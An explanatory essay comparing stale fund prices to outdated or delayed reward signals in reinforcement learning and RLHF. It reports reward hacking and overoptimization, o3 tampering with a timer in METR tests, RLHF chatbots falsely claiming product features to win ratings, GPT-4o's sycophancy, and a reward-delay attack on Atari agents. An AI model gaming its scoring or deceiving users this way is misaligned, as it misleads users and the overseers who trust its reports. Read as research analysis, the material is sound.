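Private credit funds lend directly to companies. The largest ones sold to individuals are nontraded business development companies (BDCs). They are called semi-liquid because they usually buy back up to 5 percent of their shares each quarter at NAV. When investors ask to sell more than the fund will buy, the fund fills the same fraction of each request. Semi-liquid private credit funds grew from about $10 billion in 2019 to more than $300 billion in 2025, according to *Semi-liquid private credit funds are facing their first real test* (Powell, 2026).

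In the first quarter of 2026, investors asked to redeem 7.9 percent of Blackstone's fund BCRED and 21.9 percent of Blue Owl's fund OCIC. In the second quarter, requests averaged 10.3 percent of shares at the 16 funds that the rating agency Fitch tracks. *KKR’s K-FITS Met All Redemption Requests* (2026) reports that third-quarter requests at 19 funds totaled $13.8 billion, or 11.5 percent of net asset value, down from 12.7 percent. The funds paid about 40 percent of that, leaving $8.2 billion unmet. Investors in Blue Owl Technology Income asked to redeem 39 percent of its shares. With redemptions capped at 5 percent, investors making requests on that scale receive about 13 cents of each dollar they ask for.

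These figures overstate how much money investors want to withdraw, because an investor who expects to receive only a fraction of his request has reason to ask for more than he needs.

Investors who would not wait could sell elsewhere at a lower price. Murugaboopathy (2026), in *Private credit roundup*, lists several such prices from July:

| Way out | Price per dollar of NAV |
|---|---|
| Quarterly redemption, for the part the fund accepts | $1.00 |
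| Cox Capital's offer for an Ares fund | $0.85 |
| Cox Capital's offer for an HPS fund | $0.75 |
| Cox Capital's offer for an Apollo fund | $0.70 |
| Average BDC listed on a stock exchange | about $0.75 |

An index of BDCs fell 21.4 percent in the year to August 3, according to Kelly (2026), in *Sharp discounts for private credit funds*.

If a fund's assets were worth 75 cents per dollar of NAV, redeeming 5 percent of the shares at full NAV would cost the remaining holders about 1.8 percent of their shares' true value each quarter. The cap limits that loss but leaves the wrong price in place, and investors can apply to redeem again three months later.

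The discounts do not prove that the NAVs are 25 percent too high, because Cox's offers came to only about $31 million and a buyer who may wait years for his money wants a profit for waiting. The Kent Clark Center polled economists on whether funds that restrict withdrawals are substantially overvalued. Darrell Duffie of Stanford thought their accounting values were probably above market value. John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution objected that such assets have no "true market value". Campbell Harvey of Duke cited two funds with the same assets, one of which traded 20 percent below the other, and attributed the gap partly to stale values and partly to the funds' different structures.

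### Stale values or a run?

In *The Fragility of Semi-Liquid Private Credit Funds* (2026), Fang, Goldstein and Zeng studied what these funds do when investors leave. Knowledge at Wharton presented the research to a wider audience in *Why Semi-Liquid Private Credit Funds Are in Fragile Territory* (2026). Powell summarizes the study's figures, which come from the filings of 59 funds from 2024 to 2026.

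Cash averaged 5.6 percent of net assets, enough to cover roughly one quarter's redemptions at the cap. Loans due within the next quarter added less than 0.5 percent. When net outflows rose by 1 percent of net assets, funds sold illiquid loans worth about 0.9 percent and took on new debt of about 1.3 percent. They also delayed some payments. New investment tended to fall as redemptions rose.

A fund that holds illiquid loans may have to sell some of them or borrow to pay investors who leave. Either one costs the remaining investors money, even if every loan is valued correctly, so each investor has a reason to leave before the others. Fang and colleagues conclude that quarterly caps on withdrawals do not remove the danger of a run.

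The evidence on stale values is narrower. In 2025, investors began to worry about loans to software companies. Quarterly net flows at funds with more of these loans were then lower than at other funds, by 2.7 percent of net assets. The gap was larger for funds with inflated NAVs, as one would expect if investors were leaving at prices they thought too high. It was also larger for funds with more debt, higher borrowing costs or fewer assets they could sell quickly. Bad news about software both makes an old NAV too high and makes the loans harder to sell, so it is not possible to tell from this episode how much each contributed to the withdrawals. The sample is also short and dominated by a single shock.

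A better test is whether the stated values later fall toward the outside prices. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia cited a precedent to the Kent Clark Center. When the pandemic began in 2020, nontraded real estate funds did not mark down their properties. Their NAVs were far above the prices of listed funds, and the nontraded funds performed worse over the following year.

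## Late rewards and outdated reward models in reinforcement learning, 2022 to 2026

Most reinforcement learning algorithms assume that the reward arriving at each step belongs to the action the program has just taken. Unlike a mutual fund, which records whose money bought which shares, they keep no record of which action earned each reward. *Reward Delay Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Feng and colleagues, 2022) showed that training can go badly wrong when that assumption fails.

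They studied Q-learning, in which a program keeps an estimate, *Q*(*s*, *a*), of the total reward it can expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step it moves the estimate toward what it has just observed:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *h* [*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

Here *r* is the reward that just arrived, *s*′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available in that state. The discount *γ* makes later rewards count for less, and *h* sets how far each update moves the estimate. Sarkar and colleagues attacked a version in which a neural network computes the estimates.

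The rule applies whether or not *r* came from *a*. Suppose a program alternates between action A, which earns 1, and action B, which earns 0, and every reward arrives one step late. Let *γ* be 0 and *h* be 0.5.

| Step | Action | Reward earned | Reward delivered | *Q*(A) | *Q*(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |

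The program now prefers the worthless action, although every reward had the right value. If the rewards had arrived on time, the last two entries would be 0.75 for A and 0 for B. If the program chose at random instead of alternating, the delivered reward would be unrelated to the current action. Both estimates would hover around 0.5, and the program would learn no lasting preference.

### An attacker who controls the timing

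In the experiments, an outside attacker had taken over the scheduler, the software that decides when each of a robot's computing tasks runs. The attacker could read the learning program's memory but not change it. The attacker could also delay a reward by up to eight steps, swap it with another or drop it, but not alter its value.

Sarkar and colleagues tested the attack on programs learning two Atari games. In Pong, where the first player to 21 points wins, the programs scored close to −21, the worst possible result. In Breakout they scored almost nothing. The attacker used a neural network to choose which stored reward to release, but releasing rewards at random did about as much damage. Doubling the maximum delay to 16 steps made little difference. Programs that had already learned to play well lost their skill when they continued training under attack.

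Even with a defense that accepts rewards only in the order the system computed them, the attacker could delay or drop rewards, and the Pong score fell to about −20.

Careful timing mattered more when the attacker wanted a particular behavior, such as not moving in certain states. A simple rule that worked well was to release the largest stored reward when the program behaved as the attacker wanted and the smallest when it didn't.

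The attacker is the exploiter in these cases. The learning program has no information newer than its reward and gains nothing from the delay, so it resembles a fund's long-term holders more than a market timer.

Delay alone is also less harmful than these scores suggest. The thesis *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that a late reward has little effect on a program's final performance if training can still match it to the right action. Labeling each reward with the step that earned it would therefore undo the delays, but it would not restore the rewards the attacker dropped or correct human ratings that are wrong because they were given too early.

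### How a reward model falls behind

A reward model can fall out of date even when every score arrives on time. RLHF usually starts with a language model that developers have trained to imitate good answers. Call this starting policy π₀. The reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of π₀'s answers. If *r̂*(*y*) is the score for answer *y*, the model's predicted probability that people prefer *y*₁ to *y*₀ is

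1 / (1 + exp[*r̂*(*y*₀) − *r̂*(*y*₁)]).

As training changes the policy, its answers become less and less like those people judged.

Suppose an answer's true quality depends only on its length in words, *L*, and equals 10 − |*L* − 200|/20, so the ideal answer has 200 words. The starting policy writes answers of 50 to 150 words, and the reward model can represent only linear functions of length. Over that range it can fit people's preferences perfectly with *r̂* = *L*/20. Training then pushes the policy toward longer answers, which are better up to 200 words. The score and the true quality are both 10 at that length, but at 300 words the score is 15 and the quality has fallen to 5.

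Researchers usually measure how far a policy has moved from π₀ by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, in nats. They take the natural logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under the current policy to its probability under π₀, then average over the current policy's answers. Developers often subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to this divergence, to keep the policy near the answers people judged.

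### The rise and fall of the true score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models of the GPT-3 generation. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained much smaller "proxy" reward models on most of those labels. They then optimized policies against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

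The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. This is called overoptimization. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

*R* = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*) for reinforcement learning, and

*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*) for best-of-*n* sampling,

where best-of-*n* means drawing *n* answers from the starting policy and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. The coefficient *α* reflects how much the optimization helps early on, and *β* reflects how quickly the benefit wears away. Under the second formula, the gold score peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose that formula using values of *n* up to 1,000 and then confirmed its prediction for *n* = 60,000.

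They traced the two coefficients to different faults. A proxy score contains random error, so a policy trained to maximize it will partly select answers whose errors raise their scores. In their simple model, if true quality and error have equal variance, only half of any increase in the proxy score reflects better quality. That slows the improvement but cannot make the gold score fall. They attributed the fall mainly to answers outside the proxy's training data, like the 300-word answers above.

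Gao and colleagues thought their policies were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that their formulas might not hold for models that could do so. Models have since become able to tamper with how they are scored, as o3 did with the timer in METR's tests, so the 2022 curves are a poor guide to how far developers can safely optimize a current model against a proxy.

### Retraining the reward model in rounds

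The natural remedy is to collect new judgments on the policy's latest answers, retrain the reward model and continue. The first formula gives a prediction for this. If developers cover the same total distance in *k* equal rounds, each with a fresh reward model, the gold score is

*k* × (*d*/*k*)[*α* − *β* log(*d*/*k*)] = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d* + *β* log *k*).

Retraining therefore adds *βd* log *k*. The second round contributes 0.69*βd*, the third 0.41*βd* and the fourth 0.29*βd*. Retraining does not reduce the random error in *α*.

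Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the experiment for four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Their policy had 410 million parameters and most of their reward models had 70 million. A 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the preferences on 1,000 instructions per round. They repeated nearly every variant with eight random seeds.

With one round, the gold score collapsed once the policy had moved about 200 nats, and turned negative. In the fourth round, when the policy restarted from π₀, the score stayed positive even at large distances, however the researchers combined the old and new judgments. For most methods the gains shrank after the third round, and every method still showed some overoptimization after the fourth. These results roughly agree with the formula but are not a clean test of it, because the formula assumes that the policy continues from where the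 last round left it, whereas Wolf and colleagues got their most reliable results by restarting it from π₀ each time.

Policies carried over from one round to the next often failed to recover, so a better reward model does not by itself undo what a policy learned from a worse one. When each round began with the previous round's policy and used an equal-sized sample of all the judgments so far, the average gold score never rose above zero in rounds three and four.

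Pooling the judgments from every round produced the best training data. The larger amount of data doesn't seem to explain the whole advantage, because a mix of old and new judgments, cut to the size of one round, still did slightly better than the newest round alone. Unlike yesterday's closing price, which is useless for valuing a fund once Tokyo opens, a judgment that one short answer is better than another remains true after the policy has started writing long ones. The reward model becomes outdated because its data leave out the policy's new answers.

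Several newer systems update the scorer throughout training. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) uses the term "critic staleness" for feedback that no longer fits the policy's current failures, and trains the critic alongside the policy. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) does the same with written scoring criteria, switching between updating the policy and updating the criteria depending on how informative the rewards still are. In the robotics paper *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), robots performed better when the reward model adapted along with the policy than when it stayed fixed, even with the same amount of data and policy training. This makes it less likely that retraining helps only by adding data.

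### Reweighting the old judgments

New human judgments are slow and expensive to collect. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) tried to fit the reward model to the current policy using the judgments they already had.

They first argue that more judgments of the old policy's answers cannot fix the problem. As the number of judgments grows, the reward model approaches its best possible fit to the old policy's answers, which is generally not the best fit to the current policy's answers. In the length example, a million answers of 50 to 150 words give the same straight line as a hundred.

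The argument depends on the reward model being too simple to represent people's preferences exactly. A more flexible model could learn the bend at 200 words if its data included some long answers. The old policy would produce some given enough samples, because a language model gives every answer some small probability. With unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, the old policy's answers would therefore be sufficient. Nobody has either, so the claim is right in practice but too strong as a general rule.

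Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how much extra data helps when all of it comes from a fixed starting policy. They trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 pairs of answers judged by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For each reward model, the highest gold score that best-of-*n* could reach, with *n* up to 8,192, grew in line with √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, a √(log *M*) curve explained 99.2 percent of the variation, compared with 57.1 percent for a straight line in *M*.

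They also proved a limit of this form in a simplified setting where the true quality of answers follows a bell curve. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, so they can at most identify the best of those, and the best of *m* random draws from a bell curve improves only as √(2 log *m*). More old data therefore helps, but extremely slowly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log *M*), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by about 40 percent, and doubling the gain from 600 comparisons would take 600⁴, or about 130 billion.

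Ackermann and colleagues instead give each old comparison a weight. If π is the current policy, and people preferred answer *y*₁ to answer *y*₀, the weight is

*w* = [π(*y*₁) × π(*y*₀)] / [π₀(*y*₁) × π₀(*y*₀)].

Suppose the starting policy occasionally wrote 300-word answers, and the current policy is 100 times as likely to write each of them. A comparison between two such answers gets a weight of 10,000 (100 × 100), so the reward model now fits long answers well but short ones less well. However, the fit depends on only a few comparisons, and if the starting policy never wrote a long answer, the data contains no long-answer comparisons to reweight.

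In the main test, a one-billion-parameter language model learned to summarize Reddit posts. The researchers retrained the reward model after every 100,000 training samples and counted how often a gold model preferred the new summaries to reference summaries. Ordinary RLHF won 62.9 percent of the time. The corrected method won 71.4 percent with one retraining and 73.6 percent with two. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano as the judge instead of the gold model, the win rate rose from 57.0 to 70.4 percent.

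Whether the reweighting produced these gains is much less certain. Large weights make the results erratic, so the researchers raised every weight to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of 10,000 into about 1.01. They also changed the KL penalty, measuring it from the most recent policy instead of from π₀. In a separate single-run comparison, ordinary training won 59.6 percent of the time, the new penalty with the old reward model won 67.5 percent, and the full method won 68.6 percent with one retraining and 71.7 percent with two. About two thirds of the total improvement therefore came without correcting the reward model. The 1.1-point difference between the new penalty alone and the full method with one retraining is smaller than the variation between random seeds in the main test.

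The old reward model was evidently still a useful guide well past the point where the original penalty had stopped the policy. The signal looked outdated partly because the policy was restricted too tightly.

### Using the policy's internal states

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, update the reward model at every training step. Their method passes each answer to the reward model along with the policy's latest hidden states, the long lists of numbers a language model computes as it processes text, and gradually increases the hidden states' influence on the score. The updates take little compute because they change only the small parts of the reward model that read the hidden states and produce the score.

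On AlpacaEval 2, a standard test of chatbot answers, the method raised the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 30.2 to 38.2 percent. On summaries, it raised a smaller model's win rate from 75.3 to 81.6 percent. The hidden states seem to matter, because replacing them with random noise lowered the Llama model's rate to 26.4 percent. A related method that updated the scoring part without the hidden states also did little better than ordinary training.

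No person judges any of the new answers. At each step, the method takes the answers that its own reward model scored highest and lowest, and trains that model as if people had preferred the highest-scoring ones. If the reward model wrongly favors long answers, the updates will reinforce that bias. Fair value pricing worked because New York prices contained news that Tokyo's closing prices lacked. But the hidden states contain fresh information only about the policy, not about what people would think of its new answers.

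Huang and colleagues also report that the reward model's agreement with recorded preferences rose from 72.3 percent to 77.4 percent after training with one policy and to 78.6 percent with another. They measured this improvement on a fixed set of test answers, so it does not establish that the reward model had kept up with the policy's latest answers. Testing that would require new judgments of those answers. There is also a risk that training might shape the hidden states to raise the score, since they are now part of the reward model's input.

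### Is an old reward model like a stale price?

A fund's price goes out of date because the market moves, even if the trader does nothing, whereas a reward model goes out of date mainly because training changes the policy. If developers left the reward model and the policy alone for a year, and people's preferences did not change, the reward model would score the policy's answers as well as before. The lag *L* in the first section's formula therefore has no direct counterpart here. How outdated a reward model is depends mainly on how far training has moved the policy since people last judged its answers.

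Even that distance is an imperfect guide. Gao and colleagues note that a policy can move in ways that affect neither score. It might, for example, change how it greets the user. A policy can also move a long way without its reward becoming exploitable, if the scorer is good. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), an AI judge scored 25,600 answers from a policy in training, none of them used to calibrate the judge. Over 100 training steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy. The run was short, though, and the questions had right answers, which probably makes them easier to judge than an essay.

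When a reward model becomes outdated, all three conditions from the first section can hold: its errors are regular enough for training to find, the policy gains reward from them before the next retraining, and nobody takes those gains back. Wolf and colleagues reset the policy to π₀ each round, which breaks the third condition by discarding whatever the policy had learned from the previous reward model's mistakes.

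One objection is that the comparison with prices is unnecessary because statisticians have long studied this problem as covariate shift. Covariate shift occurs when a model is applied to inputs unlike those it was trained on. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls reward model failure "the alignment analogue of covariate shift". *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) treats it mathematically as a reweighting of the starting policy's answers, and the correction that Ackermann and colleagues use comes directly from the covariate shift literature.

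The objection is right about the mathematics, and it explains better than the price comparison why age is irrelevant. But in most examples of covariate shift, nobody changes the inputs to exploit the model. For instance, in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury (2025) trained reward models on English discussions and tested them on Korean, Thai and Chinese translations, which were not written to exploit the models' errors. Accuracy was only about 62 percent, and aligning the models' internal representations of the languages raised it to about 66 percent.

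A policy adapts to its reward system during training. *EvoRS* (2026) describes a loop in which the reward system shapes each policy update, and the updated policy changes which answers the reward system has to score. Suppose a reward model scores new answers of equal quality, rating half of them one point too high and half one point too low. If the answers were new only because the language or the users had changed, the errors would average zero. But suppose training multiplies each answer's probability by the exponential of its score, exp(*r̂*), which is a standard idealized form of training with a KL penalty. The overrated answers then grow from 50 to 88 percent of the policy's output, and the average error rises from zero to +0.76.

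Mutual funds whose prices were right on average still lost money to traders who chose which days to buy. A reward model can likewise be accurate on average and still score a policy's answers too highly, because the policy can choose which answers to give. Testing accuracy on a random sample of answers doesn't detect this problem, since the errors that matter are in the answers that training is about to favor.

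Selection can do this damage even when the reward model is new. Best-of-*n* draws all its candidates from the starting policy, whose answers the reward model was just trained on, yet the gold score still falls if *n* is large enough, because very high-scoring answers are rare in the training data from the start. Some overoptimization therefore comes from selecting for errors the reward model always had, and the rest comes from the reward model being out of date. Developers can estimate how much is due to an outdated model by having people judge the policy's current answers, retraining the reward model on those judgments, and measuring how much the gap between the score and the true quality shrinks.

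## Ratings given before the consequences are known, 2025 to 2026

Even a new reward model can be wrong if it was trained on ratings people gave before they knew how the advice would turn out. Someone who asks a chatbot which television to buy usually rates the answer when the conversation ends, a week before the television arrives.

The rating is therefore the customer's forecast, made after reading the answer, of the value they will eventually get. A chatbot can raise the rating by leading the customer to a better television or by making them expect more from the same one, and training rewards both equally. This is the delayed signal described in the first section, and the chatbot is in the roofer's position whenever it knows something about the product that the customer does not.

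### Training a shopping assistant

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this in a simulated online store. Each scenario offered three products of one kind, with prices and eight features apiece. The chatbot could see the full listing, but the customer had to ask about it. The customer had one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution, and the researchers scored the result as follows:

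| Customer's choice | Utility |
|---|---|
| Buys nothing | 0 |
| Buys an item without the required feature | −1 |
| Buys an item with the feature | Lowest price of any suitable item ÷ price paid |

A customer who pays $1,860 for an 8K television when another costs $1,438 therefore scores 0.77.

A Llama model with 70 billion parameters played the customer. It consulted chatbots from two stores, decided what to buy and said which store's service it preferred. In ordinary RLHF, it judged before learning anything about the purchase. In the new method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), the same model also simulated what happened next, and the customer saw that outcome before judging. In the main version, called partial hindsight, the customer learned about the purchased item but not the other two items.

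The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons for each task and used them to train smaller Llama models. They tried two training methods: PPO, which uses a separate reward model, and DPO, which adjusts the policy directly from the comparisons. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Training | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|
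| PPO, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

No purchase scores below −1, so an average of −0.71 means at least 71 percent of customers bought something without the feature they required. They were almost perfectly satisfied with the service. Satisfaction rose during ordinary training while utility fell, and the same happened when the researchers trained chatbots to recommend restaurants and online courses.

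The follow-up paper *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined what the chatbots told customers. The researchers edited the cheapest product's listing so that the required feature was present, absent or unspecified. When the feature was unspecified, an 8-billion-parameter model claimed it was present 20.9 percent of the time before RLHF and 84.5 percent afterward. When the feature was listed as absent, the rate rose from 11.8 to 67.9 percent. The three cases were equally common, so the listing supported about 73 percent of the model's positive claims before RLHF and 39 percent afterward.

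The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs by asking it multiple-choice questions. After training, the model's claims followed its beliefs less closely, though it was not much more confused about the products. It still had the information the customer needed, but training had rewarded it for giving a more attractive answer.

### What shoppers thought before and after

Liang and colleagues also recruited 200 people, who each shopped in one of ten scenarios. Half dealt with a chatbot trained on immediate ratings and half with one trained on partial hindsight. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the item.

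| | Immediate ratings | Partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings hardly differed, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot. The average rating of the chatbot trained on immediate ratings later fell by 1.09 points. Someone who knew how it had been trained could have predicted that revision, and predictable revision is the general test for an exploitable signal in the fund studies.

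The differences are large, but the reported significance levels (as small as 4 in a billion) overstate the strength of the evidence. The chatbots' replies were written in advance, so the ten people who dealt with the same chatbot in the same scenario saw much the same answers. This makes the evidence closer to ten independent comparisons than to 200. The participants also didn't spend their own money or have to live with a bad television.

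Evidence from everyday use is thinner. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to rate their own chatbot conversations and then to rate them again when a related email appeared, on average 44 hours later. Trust changed in 40 of 71 pairs of ratings and fell in 32 of those 40. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned that the policy had been repealed. The fall in trust was barely significant (*p* = 0.045), and none of the other four qualities in the main comparison changed significantly. Eight participants are too few to establish the effect, but the result is a reason to run a larger study.

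### The hindsight theorem

Liang and colleagues support their method with a theorem about a rater who sees only the first *N* steps of what follows a conversation. Suppose each step brings a reward between *r*ₘᵢₙ and *r*ₘₐₓ, and rewards are discounted by a factor *γ* per step. Let *Δ* be the total value of one conversation minus that of another, counting all their consequences. A rater who knows all those consequences prefers the first conversation with probability *σ*(*βΔ*), where *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*x*)) and *β* measures how reliably the rater picks the better one.

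The theorem says that a rater who sees only *N* steps prefers the first conversation with a probability between

*σ*(*β*(*Δ* − *ε*)) and *σ*(*β*(*Δ* + *ε*)), where *ε* = *γ*ᴺ⁺¹(*r*ₘₐₓ − *r*ₘᵢₙ)/(1 − *γ*).

In the proof, the two conversations' rewards can differ by at most *r*ₘₐₓ − *r*ₘᵢₙ at each step the rater doesn't see, and *ε* is the discounted sum of these maximum differences. Ordinary RLHF is the case *N* = 0. As *N* grows, *ε* shrinks toward zero and the rater's choice approaches the one a fully informed rater would make.

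For example, with rewards between 0 and 1, *γ* = 0.9, *β* = 1 and *Δ* = 1, a fully informed rater prefers the better conversation 73 percent of the time.

| Steps seen (*N*) | *ε* | Possible range for the rater's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | almost 0 to almost 100% |
| 10 | 3.1 | 11 to 98% |
| 30 | 0.38 | 65 to 80% |
| 50 | 0.05 | 72 to 74% |

If consequences last longer, the rater has to see many more steps. With *γ* = 0.99, reducing *ε* to 0.38 takes about 550 steps instead of 30.

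At *N* = 0 the theorem gives no useful guarantee, but that does not prove that ordinary RLHF goes wrong. The theorem also does not cover what went wrong in the store, because it assumes a rater who ignores everything after step *N*. A real customer guesses what will happen after that step, and the chatbot can influence the guess. The case that immediate ratings encourage deception therefore rests on the experiments and the forecasting argument. The theorem also shows that raters who see real consequences for long enough have little left to guess about.

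A judge can rate an action less accurately when it sees little of what follows. In an example from *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026), an AI judge scored the steps of an agent that had to heat a mug. It gave the step of opening the microwave 0.18 when it saw only the immediate result, 0.66 when it also saw the agent heat the mug, and 0.76 when it saw the whole run.

### When the simulated future is wrong

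The theorem assumes that the rater sees the real outcome, but in RLHS the rater sees a simulated one. Liang and colleagues argue that an inaccurate simulator is tolerable because its predictions do not depend on what the chatbot told the customer. Overpraising a television does not make the simulated television better, so the chatbot has no incentive to do it.

This argument rules out one way of gaining reward but leaves another. If the simulator wrongly predicts that cheap televisions never break, the chatbot will learn to recommend cheap televisions, without saying anything false about them. Making the simulator's predictions independent of the chatbot's words does not prevent this, because the chatbot still influences which television the customer buys. As with an outdated reward model, the error only has to be regular enough for training to find it.

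The researchers also tested a weaker simulator by having the 7-billion-parameter model predict the outcomes itself. After PPO training, utility was 0.12 with this simulator, 0.18 with the large one, and −0.71 with immediate ratings. That is encouraging, but the outcomes were easy to simulate, because whether a television has 8K resolution depends on a listing the researchers had written. Predicting whether a student will benefit from a course, or whether a couple should separate, is far harder. A better test would give the simulator a consistent bias and measure how much the policy learns to exploit it.

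The simulated customer also learns nothing about products it did not buy. In one reported failure, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models qualified, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained on partial hindsight mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it, found that the racks were adjustable, and had no reason to complain. In the human study, people who bought nothing learned nothing further, so a chatbot that talked them out of a good purchase would not have been penalized in the ratings.

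### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made the model much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

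The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users before the release, and they seemed to like it. But the test relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. It shared the new reward's main weakness, because a chatbot that has learned to win immediate approval should do well on such measures. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the user results were good. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see the problem, and it changed the model's standing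 instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The case fits the delayed-signal explanation but does not rule out other causes. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that removed only the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Waiting to collect the ratings might not have fixed them either, since some people may still like flattery after it has harmed them.

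### A simulated business over 90 days

In the store, each conversation affected only one purchase. Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, studied decisions whose effects overlap for months. In their simulation, an AI agent buys fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler for 90 days. It starts a new conversation each morning and can rely only on the business records and its own notes.

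Many of the costs appear late. When shelves are empty, there is no record of the customers who wanted to buy. In some versions, restaurants that receive incomplete deliveries gradually order less, and three weeks of 10 percent shortfalls can cost two thirds of their business. The agent can prevent shortfalls by authorizing emergency purchases at about 2.5 times the wholesale price, but this uses cash. The score is the change in the value of the business after the last day.

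The study covered 16 models on 18 tasks, with 859 scored runs. A simple, fixed buying rule earned $6,412 on average, and only three models beat it. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged $7,275, while Gemini 4 Carbon made $7,703 and GPT-6 Astra came first with $7,749. A program written to follow expert wholesalers' practices earned $10,795. In 323 runs of nine models where shortfalls drove customers away, the agent wrote down the connection in 21.4 percent of runs. It did so and also protected all its accounts within three days in only 3.7 percent.

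The team first tried to teach a model one skill, restocking onions, by scoring each morning's decision separately. Those scores rose, but the value of the business after 90 days fell. The reward had encouraged large onion orders, and early versions of the agent ordered so much that the warehouse refused up to 306 cases in a quarter. The paper gives no figures for the rise in scores or the fall in value.

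Delay was only part of the cause. Onions share delivery trucks and cash with every other product, so a score for onions alone would miss some costs even without a delay. Grading the whole quarter closes the gap "by construction", as Bansal and colleagues put it, because the reward then counts refused deliveries, fees and spoilage. Training can still fail to find a better policy with this reward.

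The main training experiment started Qwen3.8-27B, an openly available model, from saved mornings between days 60 and 85 of other models' runs. The model played to the end of the quarter four times from each morning. A run earned a reward of 1 if it finished with more profit than the original run and 0 otherwise.

The model's average loss on a business it had never seen fell from $5,984 before training to $4,495 after, with the same instructions both times. The improvement of $1,489 had a standard error of $1,133, so it could easily be chance. The change in behavior was clearer. The trained model canceled its protection of customers once per quarter on average, down from 5.8 times, and quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from three in 12 to one in 12. Including late costs in the reward corrected the goal, but the model still spent far too much on emergency purchases and the business still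 lost money.

### Choosing a faster substitute

Many companies cannot wait for the real outcome, so they train on a signal that arrives sooner. *GenRec* (2026) describes a Netflix recommendation system whose rewards include estimates of how strongly a viewer's immediate engagement correlates with long-term satisfaction. Netflix uses these estimates because measures of long-term satisfaction are noisy and arrive late.

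A correlation can mislead, however. Suppose frequent visitors to a website open more notifications and also buy more, whichever message they receive. Opens and purchases are then correlated across people, but the message that gets the most opens may still produce the fewest purchases. A program rewarded for opens would choose that message.

Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, offer a protocol for catching such mistakes before a program goes live. It applies to programs that choose one of several messages for each user, and it has five checks:

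1. Do the messages that score best on the fast reward also do best on the real outcome?
2. Does choosing a message for each person beat sending everyone the same one?
3. Does the reward arrive often enough for the program to learn from it?
4. Are the margins of error correct, and is the expected gain large enough to detect?
5. How long will it take before anyone can trust the result?

In a test on artificial data, the fast reward had a correlation of 0.77 with the real outcome across users, but it ranked the messages in exactly the reverse order. A program that maximized it chose the worst message and did 50 percent worse than choosing at random.

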